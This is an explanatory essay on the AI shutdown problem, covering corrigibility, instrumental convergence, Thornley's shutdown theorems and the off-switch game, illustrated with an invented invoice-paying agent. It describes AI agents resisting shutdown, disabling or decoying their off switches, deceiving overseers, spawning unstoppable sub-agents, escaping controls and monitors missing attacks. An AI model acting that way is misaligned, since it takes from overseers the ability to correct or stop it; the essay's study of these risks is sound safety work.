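# The off-switch problem: what a shutdown button can and cannot do to keep an AI system within its role

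## The case for an off switch

An off switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any means by which people can halt it while it is running, such as pressing a button on a screen, typing a command, withdrawing a password or unplugging the power cable. The idea that such a switch could keep intelligent machines in their place is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than people do. He conceded that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not discuss whether cutting the power would work, which moments would be strategic, or who would choose them.

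Turing granted in passing that people could shut a machine down, and this has since become a common answer to worries about AI. US President Donald Trump said in 2026 that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). In July of that year, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). Philosophers take the answer seriously too. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls it a natural objection to the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin.

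### Why a switch appeals

Much of the appeal of an off switch is that people need to know very little to use it. To build a machine that does the right thing unsupervised, its designers would have to write down what people want from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a person cannot do this correctly, and *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that the chance of getting it right on the first try shrinks as the goals grow more complex. Someone with an off switch doesn't need a theory of human values. They only have to see that something is going wrong, and can press the same button whether the cause is a programming error, a badly stated goal or a criminal feeding the system forged documents.

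An off switch also copes with failures that nobody foresaw. Turing argued in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but that they may give the order without knowing its consequences, much as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. He thought people should be pleased when a machine surprises them. If machines can surprise people, there is a reason to want a safeguard that does not depend on predicting how.

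Trains, escalators and petrol pumps already have emergency stops. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt the process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, cites these systems as a precedent. AI also runs on physical equipment, and whoever controls that equipment can unplug it. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, interviewed in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and believes that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

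The best thing about the argument, though, is what happens after the stop. When programmers find a bug in a contemporary system, Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015, they can simply stop it and modify it however they like. So nobody has to get the system right at the outset. It is enough to notice each mistake, halt, repair and start again, which is how people have made most of their other machines tolerably safe. (Engineers of those machines do not rely on the emergency stop alone. They class it as a complement to fixed guards, which keep a hand away from the blade without anyone having to react.)

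### An agent that pays invoices

An invented example helps show the assumptions behind the argument. A furniture maker buys from two hundred suppliers and uses an AI system to pay them. When an invoice comes in, a department manager approves or rejects it in the accounting software. The AI system collects the approved invoices, checks that each one comes from a supplier on the company's list, and instructs the bank to pay. The finance manager has an off switch, a button that ends the program and cancels its access to the bank account.

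This system is an agent, an AI system that takes actions in steps towards a goal rather than only answering a question. If a chatbot calls an invoice suspicious, nothing happens until a person acts on the answer, whereas the payments agent moves money itself. The furniture maker is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Its assigned role is limited to the tasks and decisions the company has given it. Paying approved invoices to known suppliers is part of that role, but approving an invoice, adding a supplier to the list or changing a supplier's bank details is not, even though the agent may well be technically able to do all of these.

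### What the argument assumes

The case for an off switch is that people can stop an AI system if it causes trouble, so the trouble will not grow large. This conclusion follows if five premises hold.

1. Somebody notices the trouble in time.
2. Somebody able and entitled to act does so.
3. The stop reaches every running part of the system.
4. The system does not interfere.
5. Stopping ends the harm, and costs less than the harm would.

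The faster an AI system works, the less time people have to notice a mistake. A finance manager who reads the ledger every evening will catch a double payment in time if the agent sends four payments a day, but not if it sends four thousand an hour. Large developers therefore use other AI systems for much of the monitoring. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after its agents escaped their intended controls in 2026 and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Scribner, a monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A test at Anthropic, another developer, had worse results. The monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks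 in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. The testers had specially designed those attacks, so the results don't measure how often a monitor misses ordinary mistakes, but they do show that trouble can go unnoticed even while a monitor is running.

Being able to stop a system is different from being entitled to stop it. A contractor with the administrator's password could stop the payments agent without being entitled to, while the chief executive is entitled to stop it but may not know which program to close. The gap widens with larger systems, because a firm that neither developed nor owns the AI can have technical control over a given means of stopping it. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that before issuing a sensible stop order, someone has to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to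 contact them. The person using the switch must also be competent to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Even a competent person with full authority may hesitate. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a research centre on AI at Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to decide before they have all the information.

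The finance manager's button ends only one program. If the agent has already scheduled Friday's payments with the bank, they will go out unless somebody cancels them there. If it has started a sub-agent, another AI agent working under its direction, to chase missing paperwork, the sub-agent may carry on. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, and Scribner writes of them, "There's no single plug to pull." Vermeer finds the local case trivial, but in Hall describes a worldwide stop as "an almost impossible thing to do". So the ease of unplugging a server is good evidence for the argument only while the system stays on servers that its operator knows about and controls.

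Most machines satisfy the premise of non-interference without anyone having to think about it. A band saw, for example, cannot stop someone from unplugging it. Soares and colleagues say it is also straightforward to program a simple agent to shut down when a button is pressed. Difficulties start once an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. It might take one of these options even without a built-in wish to survive, because staying in operation is useful for almost any other goal. Thorstad narrows the premise in a way that helps the argument. Someone worried about catastrophe needs the system to comply with a shutdown request, and not try to prevent one, only when continuing to operate would be catastrophic.

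The last premise concerns the consequences of a shutdown. Halting the payments agent prevents further payments but does not recover money that has already left the account. It also delays payment to two hundred suppliers, some of whom charge late fees. Over a single doubtful bill of $300, the finance manager would probably do better to leave the agent running and make a phone call. If money is flowing to a fraudster, she should press the button at once. Broader shutdowns cause more disruption. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that cutting power to a whole data centre is very different from cutting it to one chip. Stopping one chip disrupts little, but stopping a data centre may harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Vermeer suspects that companies would be reluctant to use even a switch that was trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them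 at a competitive disadvantage.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, which can be much less likely than any one of them holding. If each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 77 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. A defender of the switch can fairly reply that a failed stop is seldom the last chance. If the button does nothing, the finance manager can ring the bank. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, also in Hall, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop or isolate a system or let it degrade safely, so that if one measure fails, the others remain. This seems right when the failures are unrelated accidents. It is much less reassuring when a single cause defeats every attempt, for example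 when nobody has noticed anything wrong, or when the system is working against all the measures together.

### Stopping the agent and keeping it in role

If all five premises hold for the payments agent, the furniture maker can truthfully say that people can stop it. That doesn't mean the agent stays within its assigned role. For example, the agent could receive an email, apparently from a timber supplier, announcing a new bank account. It could then update the supplier's record, although changing bank details isn't its job, and pay an approved $40,000 invoice into a thief's account. All of this could happen while the off switch was working.

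An agent can also stay in its role when people have no way to stop it. It might pay approved invoices to known suppliers for years and do nothing else, even though some forgotten software update has disconnected its shutdown button. A working button lets people stop a system, but staying in role depends on what the system does while they leave it alone. The button can cut short a departure from the role without having done anything to prevent it.

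### Corrigibility, goals and expected utility

Three of the five premises depend partly on how the system behaves. Researchers call the behaviour they want corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people in charge. Soares and colleagues set out four minimum requirements for corrigibility, and each has a counterpart in the payments example.

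1. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The payments agent halts when the finance manager presses the button, and ideally hands her a list of the payments still in progress.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It does not enter a doubtful payment as office supplies so that she will not look into it.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage. If an update disconnects the button, she hears of it from the agent.
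4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any sub-agent it starts must be corrigible too, and so must stop when she presses the button.

Corrigibility covers more than not interfering when someone presses the button. An agent that does not deceive people makes trouble easier to notice, and one that builds only corrigible sub-agents ensures that they can be stopped too. Thorstad considers only problems close to the first part of the definition and leaves out deception, repair and preservation, so a result about "shutdown" in his sense may not apply to most of corrigibility. Even full corrigibility does not give an alert finance manager the authority to act or make her decision easier. It also does not keep the agent within its role, since a corrigible agent could redirect the timber supplier's money in good faith and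 then halt when told. Soares and colleagues nevertheless write that failing to achieve corrigibility "seems like sufficient reason to give up on a project".

Whether an agent is corrigible depends on its goal and on how it chooses its actions. A goal, here, is whatever outcome the agent's choices aim at, which may differ from the outcome its principal had in mind. The furniture maker wants to pay what it owes and nothing more; the agent's actual goal might be to clear as many approved invoices as possible. Much of the theory of off switches makes this precise by assuming an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function $U$, which gives every possible outcome a number for how well it serves the goal. The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

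$$\text{expected utility of action } a = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose paying a genuine invoice is worth 10, paying a forged one is worth −100, and leaving an invoice unpaid is worth 0. If the chance of forgery is 5 per cent, paying has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the agent pays. At 10 per cent, the expected utility of paying is −1, so the agent leaves the invoice unpaid. The two actions have equal expected utility when the chance of forgery is one in eleven.

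Developers do not write a table of such numbers into today's agents, and Thorstad notes challenges to describing AI agents as maximisers of goals at all. The idealisation is useful because it lets us calculate what an agent would do about its own off switch. In that calculation, a press of the button is an event with a probability and consequences, and the agent values it only by those consequences. If an agent's utility function counts only cleared invoices, it values the finance manager's pressing the button only as an afternoon in which no invoices get cleared.

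## Why a goal-directed system may interfere with its off switch

An AI system may have a reason to interfere with its off switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. For example, a payments agent whose objective counts only cleared invoices has a reason to stay on, whether or not it values its own existence, because it can't clear invoices once it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that some people think a system would interfere only if it had been programmed to protect itself, since machines have no fear of death.

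### Staying on as a means to an end

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) predicted that a chess-playing robot would try to prevent anyone from turning it off. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly against its goal. He thought this would be true whether engineers built the robot from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

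Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he wrote that it would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the incentive follows from having a purpose and nobody has to build it in.

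*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the point in general terms. Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation first. The reasoning requires a final goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that only has to finish a report by noon does not need to be running at one o'clock to finish it.

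Bostrom added that software can copy itself, so an agent may have little reason to protect one running copy if another with the same goal will carry on. Such an agent might let the finance manager press her button, but only because the button no longer stops the work. Bostrom also argued that agents have an instrumental reason to stop people from changing their final goals, since a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. This complicates the plan to halt a faulty system, repair it and restart it. A payments agent has more reason to resist a shutdown if it expects the programmers to change its goal, because it would then lose all the later afternoons of cleared invoices as well as the one it spends switched off.

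However, an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2025) observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. To test the convergence thesis, he represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. He then supposes the function is picked at random and works out what a rational agent would probably do in various decisions. He finds that the agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. He does find a bias towards choices that leave the agent with more choices later, but warns that this is different from a bias towards survival, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. They seem to overlap in the case of an off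 switch, since an agent that is off has no choices left.

Gallow's result is a good reason not to predict resistance from an agent we know nothing about. But a payments agent's desires are not randomly chosen. Its developers train it to clear invoices, which it can do only while it is running. The informal argument is therefore stronger for an agent with an ordinary job than for the unknown superintelligence Bostrom had in mind.

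Thorstad objects that the argument treats agents as if they had only one goal each. Suppose the payments agent aims both to clear invoices and to follow the finance manager's instructions. Staying on against her wishes would serve the first goal but damage the second. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals, how much each one counts and how it balances them, and the informal argument includes none of this. Thorstad thinks this gap is even larger when the predicted outcome is a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including clearing invoices. Someone who predicts that an agent would resist shutdown even when this would lead to catastrophe has to assume either that the agent gives no weight to human welfare or that something else outweighs it.

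### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, replaced the informal argument with proofs. He asks how to design an agent that meets three requirements:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the press.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

MuZero, a game-playing system built by Google DeepMind, is easy to shut down because it does not know that people can do so and has no way to stop them. Thornley focuses on agents that know about the shutdown button and can affect whether anyone presses it. (A machine "knowing" or "wanting" something can be read as the machine acting as if it did.) He also requires the agents to be competent, because if developers can make an agent safe only by making it useless, they may build a useful but unsafe one instead.

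In Thornley's model, the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone and expect a press with probability $g$. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to $f$, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to $h$. Thornley at first assumes that the choice affects nothing else. Suppose the payments agent values the outcome at 10 if nobody presses the button and at 4 if somebody does, and that it expects the following probabilities.

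| Action | Probability of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

The agent tries to prevent the press, and would give up anything worth less than 2.4 to do so. In general,

$$\text{gain from preventing} = (g - f)(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) = (0.5 - 0.1)(10 - 4) = 2.4$$

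where $V_{\text{on}}$ and $V_{\text{off}}$ are the values of staying on and of going off. The left bracket measures how much the agent can affect the press, and the right bracket how much difference the press makes to its goal. If either is zero, it has nothing to gain. If the agent values going off more than staying on, the right bracket is negative, and causing the press becomes the best option. That would be a failure too, since the furniture maker has no use for a payments agent that gets itself switched off every morning.

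This calculation assumes an expected utility maximiser. Thornley's proofs cover a wider class of agents, for which he needs only some conditions on their preferences. His First Theorem has six:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what each action would lead to and choosing on that basis.
3. It does not mind tampering as such. If two histories differ only in whether it tried to tamper with the button, it is indifferent between them.
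4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not care about shifting probability from one to the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers a higher chance of whichever prospect it likes better.

Thornley proves that any agent meeting these conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what follows a press. In the proof, the agent looks one step ahead, treats its three actions as gambles on the same two outcomes, and takes the gamble with the best chance of the outcome it prefers. The model attaches no penalty to interfering, so even the slightest preference is enough.

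Most of the conditions look hard to give up. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be little use, and one that didn't want a better chance of getting what it prefers would hardly be acting sensibly. Thornley considers the third condition, indifference to tampering, the natural one to give up.

### Sensitivity and patience

An agent could meet all six conditions and still leave the button alone if it preferred neither outcome. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that this will be uncommon in useful agents. The theorem keeps the conditions about other options and transitivity, and adds completeness, which means that the agent always either prefers one of two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference is easily broken, because an agent that is indifferent between X and Y must prefer anything even slightly better than X to Y.

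Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. In a short run, somebody shuts it down early; in a long run, it keeps going. It may find from 0 to 5 facts in either. To do its job, it should prefer more facts to fewer when it compares runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3 facts, it must therefore prefer a long run with 4 facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with 2. So each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most 6 can be ties. The agent has a preference in the other 30 or more, and in some situations that preference will give it a reason to interfere with the button.

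Ties are rarer when an agent distinguishes more grades of success. With $n$ grades, at most $n$ of the $n^2$ pairs can be ties, which is at most one pair in six for Thornley's agent and one in a hundred for an agent that distinguishes a hundred grades. The agent's preferences in the other pairs needn't all favour staying on. For example, an agent may well prefer a short run with 5 facts to a long run with none.

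In practice, an agent usually has to give something up to interfere with its off switch. If it spends an hour disabling the button, it has an hour less for finding facts. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to interfere, which depends on its patience, meaning its willingness to take less now in return for more later. The theorem again assumes completeness, transitivity and preferences that do not depend on other options. It also assumes that the agent judges a history only by when the button is pressed and how well the agent achieves its goals at each step.

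Thornley supposes that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between shutting down at the second step and staying on for that step, finding nothing and then shutting down. The agent would therefore rather find nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than find 50 facts and then shut down, so it would give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. This requires little patience. An agent that values a fact at the next step at half a fact now would still make the trade, though only barely, since half of 101 is 50.5. An agent that values the later fact at nine-tenths of a present one would give up as many as 90 facts.

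Thornley proves only that a patient agent will accept some loss at an earlier step, either to avoid a later shutdown or to cause one. Whether accepting that loss would let it interfere with the off switch depends on its surroundings. Thornley therefore considers making agents impatient. This could work if people made sure that interference always required a greater loss than the agent would accept, but an impatient agent is also less useful. The furniture maker's agent, for example, might skip the check on a supplier because the benefit would come a week later.

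Trainers could also teach the agent to dislike tampering, so that it no longer meets the third condition of the First Theorem. They could reward it for not blocking somebody's access to the button when it has the chance. Thornley doubts that they could rely on the result, for two reasons. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training. It could still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or ask another agent to block the real one. The aversion might also be too weak. If training gives the payments agent an aversion worth 3, it would leave the button alone in the example above, where interference gains it only 2.4. But if it later finds an opportunity that makes staying on worth 100, the gain rises to 0.4 × 96 = 38.4, which outweighs the aversion.

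Thornley intends the theorems as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent will not tamper, designers must be sure that it breaks at least one of the conditions, so they can look through the conditions for one that a useful agent could break safely. His quick survey found no clear candidate, though he has since worked on a proposal that drops the completeness condition.

### What a request changes

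Thorstad does not dispute Thornley's proofs, but he argues that the model leaves out the most important event, a request that the agent stop. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it until he hears the command, and then he prefers to drop it. Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent does given its preferences when nobody has asked it for anything, and those preferences may change after a request.

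Thorstad gives two reasons why they might be. One is that people seldom demand an emergency stop for no reason, so a request is evidence that should make the agent think it more likely that continuing will end badly. Suppose that the payments agent values staying on at 10 if all goes well and at −50 if it causes a disaster, while going off is still worth 4. If the chance of disaster is $q$, staying on is worth $10(1-q) - 50q = 10 - 60q$, which falls below 4 once $q$ exceeds 10 per cent. If the request raises the agent's estimate past that point, it prefers to be off. The First Theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to get the button pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their off-switch game on a similar idea.

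The agent in the example stops only because it counts the disaster as bad. Suppose instead that its utility function counts only cleared invoices, and that the disaster would not affect those. It then learns from the request only that a press is probably coming. If it now puts the chance of a press at 0.9 and can still cut this to 0.1, the gain from preventing the press doubles from 2.4 to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the request gives it more reason to interfere.

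Thorstad's other reason is that an agent that respects what people want will not be indifferent between stopping when asked and disabling the button when asked. It therefore breaks Thornley's third condition without any special training about buttons. Thorstad thinks designers would need to train a specific aversion to tampering only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that they would care so little about people as to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

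This is a good reply to someone who argues from Thornley's theorems to human extinction, but it helps less with ordinary shutdowns. The finance manager may want to stop the agent to install an update, or because the company has found a cheaper one. In those cases her request isn't evidence of a disaster, and the agent's only reason to comply is its respect for her wishes, which Thornley doubts designers can guarantee. A disobedient agent with access to the company's bank account is also a more serious problem than a disobedient dog.

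### Situations unlike training

Developers would like training to give an agent this respect for people's wishes. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what happens when an agent meets a situation its training did not prepare it for. They consider reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent by rewarding it for good results. They assume that the trained agent has a goal, represented as a reward function that assigns a number to each state of its environment. This function may differ from the one the developers used.

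A video game called CoinRun shows how the two can differ. In training, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The rewards fit two goals: getting the coin and getting to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They assume the agent is equally likely to end up with any of these functions.

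Krakovna and Kramar's result builds on earlier work about agents with arbitrary goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where somebody can shut an agent down, most reward functions favour actions that keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli extended this from perfect optimisers to many other ways of making decisions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). But training shapes an agent's goal, so what holds for most possible goals may not hold for a trained agent. Krakovna and Kramar set out to show that the tendency can survive training.

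In one scenario, an agent enters a new state where one action is certain to shut it down. The other actions lead to states it never saw in training, and it can return to some of these repeatedly. The agent collects the reward for being off only once, but it can collect a reward each time it returns to one of those states. Later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones.

Suppose that being off is worth 10, that a repeatable state is worth 2 per visit, and that the agent's discounted number of visits to that state is 4. Shutting down earns 10 and staying on earns 4 × 2 = 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 2 and staying on earns 4 × 10 = 40, so the agent stays on. Neither state came up in training, so the swapped reward function fits the training as well as the original and is equally likely to be the agent's goal.

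If there are $n$ such repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different swapped versions that favour staying on. The share of training-compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is a half for one repeatable state, 90 per cent for nine and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. Patience matters here too. The more weight the agent gives to later rewards, the more states qualify for the swap.

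Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions that they would like others to relax. One is that rewards are never negative, which rules out an agent that expects negative reward from continuing to run. They also assume that the agent cannot return from the new state to any state from training. Their argument depends most on the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

Thorstad argues against that assumption using the example of an unattended albino snake. Most people who came across one would leave it alone, even though they had never been in that situation before. If training taught people nothing about new situations, each extra option, such as stealing the snake, killing it or frightening children with it, should make them less likely to leave it alone. We don't expect this, because people who have learned not to steal garden snakes also know not to steal albino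 ones. Thorstad cites research showing that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and use them in unfamiliar cases. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in training may therefore recognise a new one.

Thorstad seems to be right that an equal chance for every compatible goal is a poor description of trained agents. CoinRun is evidence for this. A reward function chosen at random from all those compatible with training could favour any spot on the altered levels, yet the agent ran to the end, as it always had. Training had plainly constrained what the agent did in a new situation, but it had taught the agent to reach the end of the level instead of the coin, because the two had always been in the same place. Similarly, a payments agent that was never interrupted in training might learn to finish its work instead of doing what the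 company wants. Thorstad grants that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and that adding more might make agents safer. He correctly points out that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not establish this.

### Premises still owed

People who use these arguments to predict catastrophe need evidence that agents will have goals whose pursuit favours staying on, that these goals will outweigh any concern for people after a clear warning, and that the agents will find a way of interfering whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Thornley's theorems link these claims but are not evidence for any of them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce each goal. They need a realistic account of which goals it produces, and some reason to think that the situations in their model are common.

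Thorstad also has to assume that agents give human preferences, or the harm a request warns of, enough weight that a large gain from staying on would not override them. He can fairly say that his opponents have the burden of proof, since he set out only to show that their case for existential risk is incomplete. But anyone who relies on an off switch for safety, such as a company that connects an agent to its bank account on the grounds that it can always turn the agent off, is claiming that the agent will not interfere and needs evidence for that claim. Showing that the argument for resistance is incomplete does not provide this evidence, but experiments on particular models can provide some.

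The finance manager can make herself safer without knowing the agent's goals. If she keeps the button on a separate system that the agent cannot reach, she shrinks the difference between $g$ and $f$, which reduces whatever the agent could gain by interfering. Some difference remains if the agent writes the daily report that she reads before deciding whether to press the button.

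## Making the system defer through uncertainty about human preferences

An agent would have a good reason to leave its off switch alone if it wanted to give people what they want, was unsure what that was, and expected them to press the switch only when it was about to do something they didn't want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a simple model, the off-switch game. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent in the game always does best by deferring, which means waiting for a human to decide before it acts and abiding by that decision.

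The off-switch game is an assistance game, known in older papers as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In an assistance game, a human and a machine share one utility function, but only the human knows what it is, so the machine has to learn about it from what the human does.

### Act, wait or switch off

The players are a human and a robot, which stands for any AI agent. The robot is considering a single action. The human knows what this action is worth to her, a number $U$, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; it can propose the action and wait; or it can switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

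| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the furniture maker lets its payments agent choose when to pay approved invoices, and a timber supplier offers a discount for early payment. The finance manager would normally want the discount, so paying early is worth +10. If she needs the cash for wages that week, it is worth −20. The agent gives the first case a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, so paying at once has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the agent waits and the manager makes no mistakes, she approves the good payment and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is 2 more than the agent would get by disabling the button and paying at once.

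Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth $U$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or switching off.

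A faultless human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting does at least as well as the other two moves whatever the value of $U$. It does strictly better on average if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory, which says that someone cannot expect to do worse by getting information before making a choice when getting it has no drawback. The human's choice gives the robot this kind of information about whether the action is good. The argument works even for a robot that is very confident, and it gives the robot no reason to switch itself off.

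This works only if the human's choice depends on how good the action is. If the finance manager tossed a coin to decide whether to press the button, waiting would be worth only half of 7, and the agent would do better to pay at once. Thornley's model leaves out this dependence, but Thorstad relies on it when he argues that a request to stop should change what an agent prefers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding a shutdown instruction to the assistance game, and moves that block or cause the shutdown.

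### When people make mistakes

Suppose the finance manager makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, whether the payment is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9(1-e) \times 10 - 0.1e \times 20 = 9 - 11e$$

This falls below 7 once $e$ exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Beyond that point the agent pays without asking, because it expects her to block more good payments than the bad ones are worth stopping. How many mistakes it will put up with depends on how confident it is:

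| Chance that the payment is good | Value of paying at once | Value of waiting | Agent waits if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | $7 - 13e$ | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | $9 - 11e$ | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | $9.9 - 10.1e$ | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | $9.99 - 10.01e$ | 0.2% |

An agent that is certain what a person wants will defer to that person only if they never make mistakes. We sometimes want an agent not to defer, as when the only passenger in a self-driving car is a toddler.

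People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the fixed error rate with a curve:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A person with a small $\beta$ chooses carefully, while one with a very large $\beta$ chooses almost at random. With $\beta = 5$, the finance manager would block the good payment 12 per cent of the time and allow the bad one 2 per cent of the time. Waiting would be worth 7.9, so the agent would defer. With $\beta = 10$, those figures would rise to 27 and 12 per cent, and waiting would be worth only 6.3, so the agent would pay at once.

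They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain of the action's value and when her choices track that value more closely. It has less reason to defer when its best guess is far from zero and she often overrules that guess.

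In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that made the robot more willing to wait but less valuable to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error. They showed that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the probability $p$ that the action is good, its average benefit $G$ if it is good, its average harm $L$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_G$ and $r_L$ that the human chooses correctly in each case. The robot prefers waiting to acting when

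$$(1-p)\, r_L\, L > p\,(1 - r_G)\, G$$

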